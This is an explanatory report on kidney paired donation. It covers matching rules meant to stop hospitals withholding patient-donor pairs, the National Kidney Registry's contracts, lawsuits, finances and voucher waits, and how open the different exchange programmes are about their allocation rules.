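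Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the matching rule from other causes. They calculated how many transplants are lost because platforms reward hospitals badly for the pairs they enter. If a 1 per cent better reward brings in between 2 and 6 per cent more pairs, the loss is between 55 and 120 transplants a year. That is at most half of their lowest estimate of the total loss, so a better rule, such as points for hospitals that enter useful pairs, would leave much of the problem in place. However, they couldn't measure how strongly hospitals actually respond to rewards, and the data don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from fees, paperwork, inattention or poor software.

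### What has changed since 2014

The 62 per cent figure is now more than a decade old, and the NKR's own figures don't show how many swaps hospitals still arrange internally. According to the National Kidney Registry's *NKR Report 2024 Q3* (2024), the NKR expected to facilitate about 1,700 transplants in 2024, up from 1,439 the year before, and accounted for roughly 26 per cent of all American living-donor kidney transplants. But according to its *NKR Report 2024 Q1* (2024), this count includes some transplants in which a donor gives directly to their own patient within one hospital, as well as vouchers, with which someone donates now in return for priority for another person later.

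Participation seems to have widened. Fewer than 70 hospitals had a transplant through the National Kidney Registry (NKR) between 2012 and 2014, whereas *Strategic innovations to reduce disincentives and increase living kidney donation* (Leonberg Yoo, 2025) used NKR records from 103 transplant centres. The NKR's share of American living-donor transplants for hard-to-match patients, those with PRA scores above 80, also rose from 29 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2024, according to its *NKR outcomes report* (2025). Hospitals may still be sending mainly their hardest-to-match patients, but the share would be high even if no hospital kept anyone back, because a large pool is the right place for such patients.

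Internal exchange can also work on a large scale. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes a single hospital that carried out 135 exchange transplants in 2024, more than the estimated yearly number of donors at the largest American internal programme. Half of the patients had antibodies against their own donor, and the median PRA score in that group was 93. Of the 135 patients, 29 came from compatible pairs, who didn't need an exchange but whose donors enlarged the pool. A hospital like this wastes far less by matching its own patients than a hospital with nine donors a year does.

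Newer evidence on costs is mixed. The review *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* (2026) includes figures from the Mayo Clinic, where an exchange with another hospital cost $109,769 over the first 30 days and one within the clinic cost $124,660. The clinic paid between $1,912 and $9,468 to ship a kidney and $5,539 for coordination, but after a year the total costs were similar for every type of transplant. At a large, experienced hospital, the extra fees did not make outside exchanges more expensive overall. A small hospital still has to pay for staff and contracts before its first exchange.

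Platforms have tried to make the bills more predictable. *A Kidney Paired Donation Standard Acquisition Charge* (Rees, Reece and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard charge that spares hospitals from negotiating payment and legal terms with one another. More than 40 hospitals had signed up, and 100 transplants had used the charge since 2015. Rees and colleagues credit the charge with raising participation, though some of those transplants might have happened without it.

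*Managing the Costs of Kidney Paired Donation* (Lentine, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American living-donor programmes and found that they cover the costs of exchange in a variety of ways. It also found that few programmes formally analyse their exchange volumes before deciding how much to invest. A hospital that hasn't done that analysis may be staying out of a platform, or sending it only a few pairs, without knowing whether full participation would cost it anything.

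## Which rules make it worthwhile to take part fully?

A matching rule determines what a hospital gets in return for an easy-to-match pair, though it can't lower the hospital's costs. Researchers have designed several rules meant to make entering every pair the best choice, and the largest American platform has sought the same result through its contracts. Each rule involves a tradeoff, because no rule can always find the most transplants and also be strategyproof for hospitals.

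### Seven pairs that defeat every rule

Suppose seven pairs stand in a row, and each pair can swap only with its neighbours:

S1 – N1 – N2 – N3 – S2 – S3 – N4

Pairs N1 to N4 belong to a hospital called North, and S1 to S3 belong to one called South. The largest plans have three swaps, which give six transplants and leave out one pair.

If the rule leaves out one of North's pairs, North gets three transplants. North could instead hold back N1 and N2 and swap them itself. The largest plan for the other five pairs would then match N3 with S2 and S3 with N4, so North would get four transplants. If the rule leaves out one of South's pairs, South gets two transplants. South could instead hold back S2 and S3 and swap them itself. The platform would then match S1 with N1 and N2 with N3, so South would get three. Whichever pair the rule leaves out, one hospital does better by hiding two of its pairs.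 If both hospitals do this, the total falls from six transplants to four.

Ashlagi and Roth give this example and credit the result to notes that Roth, Sönmez and Ünver wrote in 2007. Allowing three-way swaps doesn't help, because this pool has none. To stop North from gaining, a strategyproof rule can't serve both N3 and N4 when it sees only the five remaining pairs. The only plan with two swaps serves both, so the rule can make only one swap, which gives two transplants out of a possible four. A strategyproof rule without a lottery therefore can't guarantee more than half of the maximum. With a lottery, hospitals have to compare averages, and the limit rises to seven-eighths.

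### Giving each hospital what it could do alone

Under individual rationality, a weaker guarantee, no hospital gets fewer transplants than it could arrange by itself. With two-way swaps, this guarantee doesn't reduce the total number of transplants, for the same reason that priority for hard-to-match patients doesn't. With three-way swaps, it can reduce the total substantially. Suppose a hospital has three pairs that form a three-way cycle, and two of them could each join a different three-way cycle with pairs from elsewhere. The largest plan has six transplants, but only two go to the hospital's own patients. To give the hospital the three it could do alone, the platform can arrange only three in total. Ashlagi and Roth proved that the guarantee never reduces the total by more than half when swaps are limited to three pairs.

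The average loss is much smaller. In their simulations, with about ten pairs per hospital, it was always less than one transplant:

| Hospitals | Most transplants possible | Most with the guarantee | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.07 | 6.91 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 27.92 | 27.31 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 52.44 | 51.72 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 88.81 | 88.08 | 0.8% |

Withholding by every hospital cost 13 to 15 per cent in the same simulations.

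The guarantee reduces the number of transplants only slightly because hospitals mostly compete for places that the platform has to ration with or without it. A surplus pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor, can usually be matched only with an easy pair, such as a type A patient with a type O donor. There are more surplus pairs than easy ones, so the platform must leave some surplus pairs out. If a hospital could have matched one of its surplus patients internally, the platform can give that patient a place and leave out a surplus patient from another hospital, which keeps the total number of transplants the same.

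This works as long as hospitals aren't so large that their internal swaps would match more surplus pairs of some type than the number of easy pairs they bring. Hospitals with up to at least 70 pairs met this condition in the simulations. In a very large pool the remaining loss is about 1 per cent, mainly from using the few type AB patients with type O donors in two-way swaps instead of three-way ones. *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (2016) reaches a similar result for short cycles by assuming that chance decides which hospital each pair goes to, rather than that compatibility is random.

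Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that their large-pool model, in which most pairs have many possible partners, doesn't approximate well the sparse pools that platforms see, which include many highly sensitised patients. Places for these patients are not interchangeable, so the guarantee may mean losing more transplants there.

### Stopping hospitals from keeping a reserve

Even with the guarantee, a hospital may gain by holding back a single easy pair. Suppose it has one easy pair and two surplus pairs, and the easy pair could swap with either surplus pair. If the hospital enters only the surplus pairs, it can wait to see whether the platform leaves one out, then swap that pair with the easy one.

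Ashlagi and Roth designed a "bonus mechanism" to prevent this. For each hospital, the platform first reserves places for as many surplus pairs as the hospital could have matched internally. It fills the other places by drawing balls from a bin that holds one ball for each surplus pair a hospital entered, including pairs that already have a place. The reserved place is a bonus for entering the easy pair because it doesn't reduce the hospital's chances in the draw.

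In their example, the pool has six surplus pairs and three easy ones, and the hospital just described owns two of the six and one of the three. It expects 2.60 transplants if it enters all three of its pairs and 2.53 if it holds back the easy one, so it does slightly better by entering them all. They proved that what a hospital can gain by hiding pairs shrinks towards zero as the number of hospitals grows, provided that no hospital is too large. In their simulations, hospitals never gained by hiding pairs. The proof covers one match run on one platform, without chains, in the same kind of well-connected pool.

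### A coin toss for each hospital

*Mix and Match*, by Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, proposes a rule for two-way swaps that is strategyproof in pools of any kind. The program tosses a coin to assign each hospital to one of two groups, and rules out swaps between different hospitals in the same group. It then picks the plan with the most transplants among those that include as many internal swaps as each hospital could have arranged alone.

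If North and South are assigned to different groups, the program must include one internal swap for each. The best such plan swaps S1 with N1, N2 with N3, and S2 with S3, which gives each hospital three transplants. If North now hides N1 and N2, the program still swaps S2 with S3, so N3 and N4 have no partners. North ends up with two transplants instead of three, so hiding pairs no longer benefits it. If the hospitals are assigned to the same group, only the internal swaps remain, and the total is four transplants instead of six.

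Averaged over its coin tosses, Mix and Match always produces at least half of the largest possible number of transplants, because each swap between hospitals has an even chance of surviving the tosses. That guarantee is weak, given that Ashlagi and Roth's simulated platforms still achieved about 85 per cent of the maximum when every hospital withheld pairs. In simulations with realistic blood types, Mix and Match came much closer to the maximum than the guarantee requires. The bigger drawback is that it handles only two-way swaps, while chains make up most of the transplants on the largest American platform.

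Patients can have a similar reason to hide a donor. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) studies programmes in which a patient with two willing donors may have both donate, one in a cycle and the other at the start of a chain. A patient who would get a kidney with one donor has a reason not to mention the other. Here, too, no truthful rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee more than half of the maximum, but a truthful randomised rule can come close to the maximum.

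### Long chains

Chains make the conflict worse. Suppose a hospital has a non-directed donor who could start either a chain of 20 patients, all its own, or a chain of 30 that includes only 10 of its own. A platform that picks the longer chain gives the hospital a strong reason to withhold the donor from the platform.

*Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (Blum and Gölz, 2021) presents a rule for building a single long chain. The program first looks for long stretches of chain inside each hospital's own pool, then joins the stretches from different hospitals end to end. A hospital's share depends mainly on how many of its own pairs it has entered, so hiding some only shortens its stretches. The rule also removes the incentive to cheat partway through, for example by claiming that a donor has backed out and using the kidney the hospital has just received to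 start a chain among its own patients.

Blum and Gölz make the joins possible by assuming that every donor has at least a small, random chance of being compatible with any patient at another hospital. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the last 100 pairs of one stretch and the first 100 of the next give 10,000 donor-patient combinations. On average about ten of these are compatible, and the chance that none is compatible is about 1 in 22,000. But each join can waste up to 200 pairs, so the stretches must be much longer than that. They can be shorter if compatible donors are more common. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median hospital has nine donors a year, and most chains in their data had four or five transplants.

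The rule is also near-optimal only in comparison with the longest chain that spends a minimum average number of steps inside a hospital per visit. Blum and Gölz proved that no rule can match the longest possible chain without giving some hospital a reason to leave. They say their rule is not ready for use, partly because nobody has tested whether its guarantees are meaningful in pools of ordinary size.

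### Credits that carry over

Hospitals deal with a platform repeatedly, so a platform can repay a hospital later for what it contributes today. Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, built a rule on this idea. Before each run, the platform compares the number of pairs that a hospital has entered with the number *k* that it expects from that hospital, and adjusts the hospital's balance by

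4*k* × (pairs entered − *k*).

A hospital that normally has five patient-donor pairs gains 40 credits if it enters seven and loses 40 if it enters three. The program then finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses credits only to choose among plans of that size. It goes through the hospitals in random order. If a hospital's balance is zero or above, the program keeps the plans that serve the most of its patients and subtracts the difference between the most and the fewest it could have served from the balance. If the balance is negative, the program keeps the plans that serve the fewest and adds that difference to the balance.

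The factor of 4*k* means that a hospital loses more than it gains by hiding a pair. The hospital in the example can gain at most nine transplants by hiding one pair, but it gives up 20 credits, which are worth ten transplants in the long run. Each transplant won with a higher balance narrows the gap by two credits, because an honest hospital would spend one and the hiding hospital would earn one. The rule always produces the largest plan, and it avoids the problem in the seven-pair example because North and South can take turns at being left out.

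The model assumes that a pair must match in its first run or not at all, though real patients may wait for many runs. The platform must also know each hospital's expected number of pairs. An honest hospital loses credits whenever it has fewer patients than usual, and a shrinking one would keep losing them until someone revised its expected number. Agarwal and colleagues also note that credits depend only on how many pairs a hospital enters. Ten pairs of a type the pool has in surplus therefore earn as much as ten easy-to-match pairs, which the pool lacks. Blum and Gölz report that they raised concerns with Hajaj's team about whether the results are valid.

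### Paying for what a pair adds

Agarwal and colleagues would reward hospitals according to each submission's marginal product, the number of extra transplants it makes possible across the whole pool. In a pool with 10 easy pairs and 30 surplus pairs, all otherwise compatible, each easy pair swaps with a surplus pair, for 20 transplants in total. One more easy pair would add two transplants, while one more surplus pair would add none.

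On an ordinary platform, a hospital's only reward for entering a pair is the chance that its own patient gets a kidney. In this pool, a transplant is certain for an easy pair and has a one in three chance for a surplus pair. A hospital that enters two easy pairs gets two transplants, the same number it could get by swapping them internally. Under a points system, it would earn four points, each worth one transplant, and could use the extra two for its surplus patients. The platform arranges 20 transplants under both systems.

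Using their simulation of the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the researchers estimated these values for a real pool:

| What the hospital enters | Transplants added to the pool | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Type O non-directed donor | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Easy pair, few antibodies | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Surplus pair, few antibodies | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The hospital with two easy pairs expected 1.6 transplants from entering them, against two from swapping them itself. With points, entering them would earn it 2.68 transplants. Its two patients would use 1.6 of those on average, leaving 1.08 for its other patients. Subtracting the illustrative 0.4 of a transplant for fees and staff time leaves 2.28, so the hospital would still do better by entering the pairs.

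The platform adds points when a hospital enters somebody and takes one away for each transplant the hospital performs. It then looks for the best plan in which no hospital's balance falls below a set level. A platform can give hospitals only as many transplants as it produces. In a small pool, the marginal products of the submissions add up to more than that, so the platform would have to award less than each submission's marginal product. At the NKR's size, the reduction needed averages about 0.0002 of a transplant per submission.

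A points system would solve only part of the problem. Except under their most extreme assumptions about how hospitals respond to rewards, the researchers found that more transplants were lost because the market is split into many small pools than because of poor rewards. They also showed that a platform often wouldn't produce enough transplants to reward hospitals for ignoring their own costs, so they suggest reimbursing those costs as well as awarding points, or else requiring hospitals to take part. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a legal requirement would pass, because hospitals need discretion over how they treat patients. They add that a hospital could comply on paper by entering its pairs and setting the maximum distance a kidney may travel to zero.

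Points also make a patient's chances depend more on their hospital. At present, 20 surplus pairs can expect about seven transplants, wherever they registered. Under a strict points system, a hospital that entered only those 20 pairs would earn only one transplant. Its patients would lose transplants because it had entered no easy pairs, even if it had none to enter. The platform could protect them by letting point balances fall well below zero, but a hospital that was withholding its easy pairs could then run up the same debt.

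### Using strangers' kidneys to keep hospitals in

A non-directed donor can satisfy a hospital that would otherwise withhold its pairs. In the four-pair pool from the previous section, hospital A withheld pairs 1 and 4 because the three-way cycle would have served only patient 1. If a non-directed donor gives a kidney to patient 4, the cycle can go ahead and hospital A gets the two transplants it could have had alone. The total is four transplants, compared with two if hospital A withholds its pairs, and pair 4's donor can still give to somebody else.

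Csáji and Nguyen (2026), in *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors*, consider whether groups of hospitals, as well as single ones, would gain by leaving a shared exchange. They call a plan stable if no group could leave, match its own patients and donors, and give every hospital in the group more transplants than the plan does. In the worst case, the number of extra altruistic donors needed for a stable plan grows in proportion to the size of the pool. When compatibility is partly random, it grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size, so a pool ten times as large needs just a few more donors.

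In Csáji and Nguyen's simulations, 1,439 of 1,440 pools had a stable plan that produced the most transplants without extra donors. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) includes a related proof that wherever stable plans exist, at least one of them produces the most transplants. But when Csáji and Nguyen chose plans by a typical list of priorities, such as more transplants first and then shorter cycles, the result was unstable in up to 35 per cent of pools in some settings. Searching among equally good plans and adding at most three donors fixed this in every setting. Much of the instability is therefore avoidable, and a platform could check for a stable plan before it uses any extra donors.

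The donors must register with the platform itself, because a hospital that leaves would take its own donors with it. Stability also protects only against hospitals leaving. A hospital that stays can still gain by hiding some of its pairs.

Countries that share an exchange face the same problem, and researchers have proposed giving them credits. Each country gets a target number of transplants for every run. If its target is 12 and it receives 10, the system adds the missing two to what it is due later. Csáji and Nguyen see credits as a complement to their method, because credits compensate a country in later runs, while a donor can solve the problem in the current one.

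### What the largest platform did

The NKR has relied on contracts and rewards. Ashlagi and Roth suggested that a platform might require hospitals to take part fully or not at all, so that a hospital's only choice would be whether to join. The NKR's "all in" contracts come close to this. In a *New York Times* investigation, *How one father created an organ empire*, Ivory, Ashford and Gebeloff (2025) report that the registry waives subscription fees for some hospitals that agree to enter all their incompatible pairs and non-directed donors. The waiver has become more valuable as fees have risen, from roughly $2,500 a year for some hospitals in 2011 to about $30,000 in 2025.

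The registry also rewards hospitals with end-of-chain kidneys, which are left over when a donor doesn't match anyone in the registry. It gives about 500 of these a year to the hospitals that contribute most to its network. Each hospital then decides which of its patients receives one.

Hospitals that take more kidneys than they put in owe the registry the difference. Under its terms, the registry charges $1,000 a month for each kidney owed, even after the contract ends. *Recent Contract Disputes In The Transplant World*, a post on the law blog The Faculty Lounge, quotes the clause. The fee is the same for every kidney owed, unlike Agarwal and colleagues' points.

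Three hospitals went to court with the registry over these terms. The registry sued the University of Maryland Medical Center in April 2018. The University of Colorado's hospital authority sued the registry in March 2021, after its monthly charge rose from $275 to $8,275 because it owed eight kidneys. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York also sued. Colorado and Mount Sinai had tried to change their "all in" agreements, and they argued that the charges broke the law against profiting from organs. All three cases settled, so no court decided whether the clause was lawful. Ivory and colleagues report that the Colorado and Mount Sinai settlement terms are undisclosed and that both hospitals still work with the registry.

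The registry argued in the Colorado case that a hospital can avoid the fee by contributing as many kidneys as it takes. It said that without that obligation, the network would break down and patients would suffer. Garet Hil, the registry's founder and owner, told the *Times* that the charges were not meant to raise revenue. A hospital that leaves while it still owes kidneys does harm the others, and any credit system needs a way to deal with such debts.

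The lack of an end date is harder to defend. According to a post on The Faculty Lounge, Colorado's charges would be worth nearly $5 million today if they ran forever, at an interest rate of 2 per cent. That is about $600,000 per kidney, several times the $100,000 to $160,000 that a hospital receives for a transplant. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract charge that works as a penalty instead of estimating a loss, and the post expresses doubt that one hospital's departure harms the registry forever. But federal law forbids buying kidneys, so there is no market price on which to base a fair sum.

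Some doctors object to the rewards themselves as unfair to patients at hospitals outside the registry, which works with about 40 per cent of American transplant centres. Those patients can't receive an end-of-chain kidney that the registry has awarded to a member hospital, however long they have waited. Adam Bingaman, a surgeon whose current hospital subscribes, told the *Times* that when somebody offers a kidney to a stranger, "that gift should be a national resource". Hil answers that the policy gives hospitals a reason to contribute, "which is for the greater good".

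That defence depends on whether the rewards lead to more transplants. The *Times* found that living kidney donations nationwide have stayed roughly flat since the registry began. Hil says they would have fallen without it, and that they have grown at member hospitals while falling at others. Some doctors reply that the registry works with hospitals that were already thriving or had hired surgeons known for living donation. Neither comparison settles whether the rewards work, because rewards could increase exchanges by bringing in easy-to-match pairs that hospitals used to keep back, even if the number of donors stayed the same. A better test would compare the pairs each hospital entered before and after it signed an "all in" contract.

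## What could outsiders see of how kidneys were allocated?

The National Kidney Registry (NKR) holds the records needed for that comparison and decides which researchers may use them. Every platform has to protect its patients' medical records, but platforms differ in how much they publish about how they choose matches. The American government's pilot and the British scheme publish their matching rules in full. The NKR, which arranges far more transplants than the pilot, uses a proprietary matching program.

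### What each programme publishes

| | American pilot | British scheme | NKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Points table and matching rules, open to public comment | Ordered list of goals and a scoring formula | Proprietary software that weighs compatibility and many other factors |
| The results | Occasional summaries and studies | Results of match runs | Quarterly reports on waits, failed swaps and the pool |
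| One patient's case | Patients can add up most of their points, but can't see the competing exchanges | Patients can work out most of their score, but can't see the competing exchanges | Patients can't work out how the program ranked them |

The pilot became this open only gradually. It began under operational guidelines that a working group could change without public comment. According to McMahon (2023), in *Align OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Blood Type Matching Policy*, the group revised them ten times before the transplant network dropped them in October 2021. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had asked for formal policies as early as December 2009. Enforcement was another reason for the change, according to an OPTN proposal. Once the rules were policy, the network could apply its full range of penalties to a hospital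 that broke them, up to declaring it a "member not in good standing".

Anyone can now follow how a rule changes. In 2023 the network's kidney committee proposed that hospitals re-evaluate every donor in the pilot once a year and get a signature confirming that the donor knew they could withdraw. Hospitals objected that signatures were hard to get from donors who lived far away, so the committee asked them only to confirm that they had told the donor. McMahon's paper sets out the proposal, the objections and the revision. It also reports that type O patients were 61 per cent of the pilot's patients but received 42 per cent of its transplants, so critics can find evidence in the programme's own documents.

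Individual decisions are much harder to follow. When the new points table took effect in 2019, UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* described the changes to hospitals as "behind-the-scenes" and "not visible to users". A patient who isn't matched may have had no compatible donor in the pool, or may have had one and lost out to an exchange with more points. The patient might look for another donor in the first case, and waiting might be enough in the second. Patients can't tell from the published table which happened.

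Britain's rule is easier to check because the first four of its five goals are counts of exchanges and transplants. Anyone who had the pool data could solve the problem again and see whether a better plan existed. The public doesn't have that data, but Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues have worked with the real data. NHSBT is a public body, so people can request its documents under freedom of information law, a right that American law doesn't give the public over private companies.

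The NKR publishes a good deal about its results. The contents list of one quarterly report (National Kidney Registry, 2021) includes swap failure rates, unmatched patients by PRA score, the distribution of waiting times and the hospitals that contributed most. The registry has also supplied data for academic studies. In *The First 9 Years of KPD through the National Kidney Registry*, Flechner, Thomas and colleagues found that the share of patients still unmatched at the end of the year fell from 79 per cent in 2008 to 35 per cent in 2017. Garet Hil, the registry's founder, was one of the researchers.

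Outsiders cannot assess some of the National Kidney Registry's claims from a summary alone. The registry's *Outcomes Report* (2025) states that highly sensitised patients who received a kidney through the registry's swaps had a 38 per cent lower rate of kidney failure after three years than other highly sensitised transplant patients. Better matching may explain this, but the two groups could also differ in health or in time spent on dialysis.

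### The founder's companies

Most of what the public knows about the registry's finances comes from the returns it had to file as a charity. Ivory and colleagues used these returns, other business records and interviews with more than 100 people in transplant medicine for their *New York Times* investigation of 27 December 2025. They reported that the registry had arranged nearly 12,000 exchange transplants since its founding in 2007 and that about 40 per cent of American transplant centres worked with it.

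Hil started the registry after learning that he couldn't give a kidney to his ten-year-old daughter. The new charity couldn't afford to develop matching software, so his technology business, Hil & Co., did the work, at first for free. In 2012 the charity earned nearly $1.5 million from hospitals and paid Hil & Co. about $900,000 for technology, database management and rent for a shared office. By the end of 2023 its payments to the company totaled at least $39 million. The payments had become a much smaller part of the charity's budget by then, making up $8.2 million of the $68 million it spent in 2023.

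In June 2023 the registry sold its commercial operations for $2.6 million to Best Match Corporation, whose only owner and employee was Hil. The price equals about two weeks of the registry's $69 million revenue for that year. It isn't obviously too low, because the registry had only about $1 million left after expenses. But those expenses included payments to Hil's other company, so the surplus may understate what the business was worth to him. Hil told the *Times* that two independent firms had valued the business and that the board had approved the valuation. He declined to share their assessments, citing confidentiality agreements.

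The registry attributed the sale to growing revenue from billing services, which were unrelated to its charitable purpose. Brian Galle, a professor of nonprofit law at Berkeley, told the *Times* that the registry could have remained a charity but would then have faced more restrictions on its dealings with Hil & Co. He speculated that the sale was meant to keep the payments going. Hil replied that the business had changed and that the registry should not be tax exempt. He said he had never taken a salary from the charity, had invested a "significant" amount of his own money in it, and had disclosed everything.

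The *Times* could add up the payments because they were disclosed. But the registry's last charity return covers 2023, so the public can't add up the payments for later years. In *NKR in the NYT* (2025), a post on his blog Market Designer, Alvin Roth calls the registry "a private company with opaque finances". Roth often works with Michael Rees of the non-profit Alliance, so he is not a neutral observer.

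A medical board oversees the matching program. It includes donors, recipients and transplant experts, many of whom work at hospitals that subscribe to the registry. The board can spot medical mistakes, and doctors whose patients depend on the program have good reason to look for them. It is less able to protect patients at hospitals outside the registry, who have no claim on the end-of-chain kidneys that the registry uses as rewards. The American transplant network's committees also consist largely of people from transplant hospitals, but the network publishes the committees' reasons and invites outsiders to object.

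### Giving first and waiting for a kidney

Vouchers make it more important for patients to know how the registry will treat them. Under a standard voucher, a donor gives a kidney to a stranger now, and the person they wanted to help receives one from another donor when a match is found. Under a family voucher, someone with no particular patient to help now gives a kidney and names relatives or friends who could claim one in future. The National Kidney Registry (2022) reported that 60 per cent of paired donors were choosing to give first and 89 per cent of its non-directed donors were taking family vouchers.

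The scheme lets donors choose a convenient date for surgery, and nobody can back out after the program has found a match, because the donor has already given. It may also speed up matching. DocWire News' *Kidney Transplants Facilitated with Voucher-Based Kidney Donation* describes a study of 79 transplant centres, in which the average wait fell from 146 to 46 days after family vouchers began, though other changes probably contributed. The National Kidney Registry (2024) says compatible pairs, who join to get a better-matched kidney, have also shortened the wait for other patients.

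The risk falls mainly on highly sensitised patients. Ivory and colleagues found in the registry's quarterly reports since 2022 that dozens of these patients on dialysis had waited a year or more after their donors gave a kidney. At least three had waited more than four years, and one had waited seven. Doctors told the researchers about patients who became too sick for a transplant or died before they could use a voucher. Hil said donors in this situation can name someone else to receive a "backup" voucher.

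One of the patients they interviewed, Jasmine Rickey, became highly sensitised after an earlier transplant failed. Her mother gave a kidney to the registry's pool after doctors at the University of Colorado said a match could take "five minutes or five years". About two years later, when the article appeared, Rickey was still waiting and said she wished she had insisted on finding a match before her mother donated. The university said it tells patients that wait times are never guaranteed.

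These waits can be so long because very few donors are compatible. A patient with a PRA score of 99.9 per cent can accept about one in a thousand donors of compatible blood type. If about 1,740 donors a year pass through the registry and all have a suitable blood type, fewer than two a year will be compatible on average. A patient with a score of 99.99 per cent will have about one compatible donor every six years. Having the patient's own donor give first doesn't change these odds, because that kidney goes to somebody else and the patient still has to wait for a compatible stranger.

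The United States had 15,274 deceased kidney donors in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), nearly nine times as many donors as the registry handles in a year. Hil argues that the registry's software is better than the deceased-donor algorithm at finding matches for very highly sensitised patients, and says it matched 35 of them in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether 35 is a high number without knowing how many such patients were waiting. Miklos Molnar, medical director of kidney transplantation at the University of Utah, which works with the registry, told the *Times* that his programme definitely recommends against vouchers for these patients.

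The American pilot reserves its million-point bonus for patients whose donor has given a kidney but who haven't received one, and it had no such case up to 2019. Under a standard voucher, every patient is in this position until a match appears. Part of the difference is that voucher donors choose to give first, but they need good information to make that choice well. The National Kidney Registry's poster *The Voucher Program for Patients* (2025) lists among the programme's advantages that patients can start "When You Are Ready". A patient with a PRA score above 99 per cent also needs to know how long earlier patients with similar scores have waited.

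The National Kidney Registry (2025) published a 100-year simulation in which it could meet the projected demand from voucher holders in every scenario. This addresses the worry that the registry might run out of kidneys as more vouchers come due, but it doesn't show whether any of those kidneys will be compatible with a particular patient.

Hil's side cites a median wait of about two months, against several years on the list for deceased-donor kidneys. The registry's patients have generally brought a living donor, so the comparison favors the registry. The registry's quarterly reports measure waiting time from "exportability", roughly when a donor is cleared to give, until transplant. If the median comes from those figures, it leaves out patients who are still waiting. Even a median that included everyone would be the same whether the slowest tenth waited six months or six years.

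### What federal regulators can see

Federal rules apply to private exchanges mainly through hospitals. According to HRSA's *Policies*, the transplant network's rules govern transplant hospitals, tissue-typing laboratories and the organisations that recover organs from deceased donors. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* says that some of the network's rules on kidney exchange, including those on informed consent, cover every exchange programme. The other exchange rules, such as the points table, apply only to the government's pilot. Private platforms can therefore choose their own objectives and weights, as can hospitals that arrange swaps among their own patients.

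Regulators also lack some of the data they need to judge the results. Lentine, Smith and colleagues note in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that national data on living donation cover only people who donate. These data don't show which pairs a platform considered and passed over. *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* reports that the federal database also doesn't identify the patients who receive end-of-chain kidneys, so the researchers couldn't tell how far the trends they saw among minority patients reflected the way hospitals allocate those kidneys.

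Even the totals don't agree. The federal report lists 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, of which 23.4 per cent, or about 1,500, came through exchanges of any kind. The registry alone lists 1,743 for the same year. Its total includes some transplants that the government doesn't class as exchanges, but the published figures don't show how many. The number must be higher than the difference of about 240, because the 1,500 also include exchanges that hospitals and other platforms arranged.

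Officials don't appear to have acted on the *Times* investigation in 2026. Connecticut's attorney general had already declined to investigate an earlier complaint, in which a kidney donor accused Hil of channelling the charity's money into his business. Hil said he wasn't aware of it. Federal action on living donation that year concerned other matters. HRSA proposed new eligibility guidelines for a programme that reimburses donors, according to its July update (HRSA, 2026). OPTN announced in its *Emergency Policy Update to HIV and West Nile Virus Testing Windows* that hospitals would have to test living donors for the two viruses within seven days of surgery.

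The registry has continued to expand its role. The National Kidney Registry (2026) announced that it had a testing service ready a week before the new rule took effect in August, and opened it to non-member hospitals. In June, Donate Life America (2026), a charity that promotes organ donation, announced the first living kidney donation from its partnership with the registry.

### Did openness cost transplants?

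The registry, the least open of the three programmes, has arranged the most transplants. It went from 22 in 2008 to 1,743 in 2024, while the government's pilot took ten years to reach 366. Sommer Gentry, a mathematician who has done research with the registry, told the *Times*, "They beat everybody." Hil attributes its success partly to "the extraordinary investment we have made or the incentives of a for-profit business".

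The registry also argues that taxpayers benefit. Shannon, Fleming and Fonk (2025), in *U.S. Government Cost Savings Driven by the National Kidney Registry*, estimate that its 10,835 transplants up to June 2025 saved the government $3.47 billion, or about $320,000 per patient. They assume that without the registry all of these patients would have stayed on dialysis, but concede in a footnote that an unknown number might have found a donor some other way. If half would have, the savings would be roughly half as large. Lloyd Ratner, a surgeon at Columbia University, which has left the registry, thinks a large share would have, and describes the registry's fees as "basically a money transfer".

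The pilot's delays came mostly after public consultation and board approval, although doctors blamed red tape. Woodbury and Stewart put the new points table out for comment in August 2015, and the board approved it by December, but it took effect nearly four years later. The proposal for yearly donor checks went out for comment in January 2023 and reached the board in June, but took effect only in September 2025.

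The pilot also did badly when its managers were freest to change the rules. In its first two years, when its guidelines needed no public comment, it produced 27 transplants. Its main problem was that most proposed matches fell through. The registry handled such problems with contracts, paid staff and a shipping operation, none of which required a secret matching rule. The registry also grew large while still a charity, although a for-profit supplier wrote its software.

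Britain's scheme publishes its rule and still completes most of the transplants it selects. But it has advantages that the American pilot lacks, including a single national health service and no competing platforms, so its success doesn't prove that openness has no drawbacks. The Alliance also publishes its scoring rubric, and has remained much smaller than the registry. There are too few programmes, with too many other differences between them, to estimate the effect of openness on its own.

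If the registry publishes its rule, hospitals that know the exact weights can try to exploit them, for example by describing patients in ways that earn more points. A competitor could also copy a rule that took years to develop. Neither risk justifies hiding how long patients with a given PRA score wait after their donors give, or which patients receive end-of-chain kidneys. The registry could publish both, with names removed, without revealing any of its software.

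## What would let someone else check a match?

Suppose a hospital suspects that a match run wrongly passed over one of its patients. Average waiting times can't settle the matter, because the question concerns a single decision. To answer it, somebody would have to examine four things:

- the rule, which includes the objective, the weights and the tie-breaks that the platform has promised to use;
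- the code that is supposed to carry out the rule;
- the input data, meaning the pairs in the pool that day and the arrows between them;
- the decision itself, meaning the plan that the program returned.

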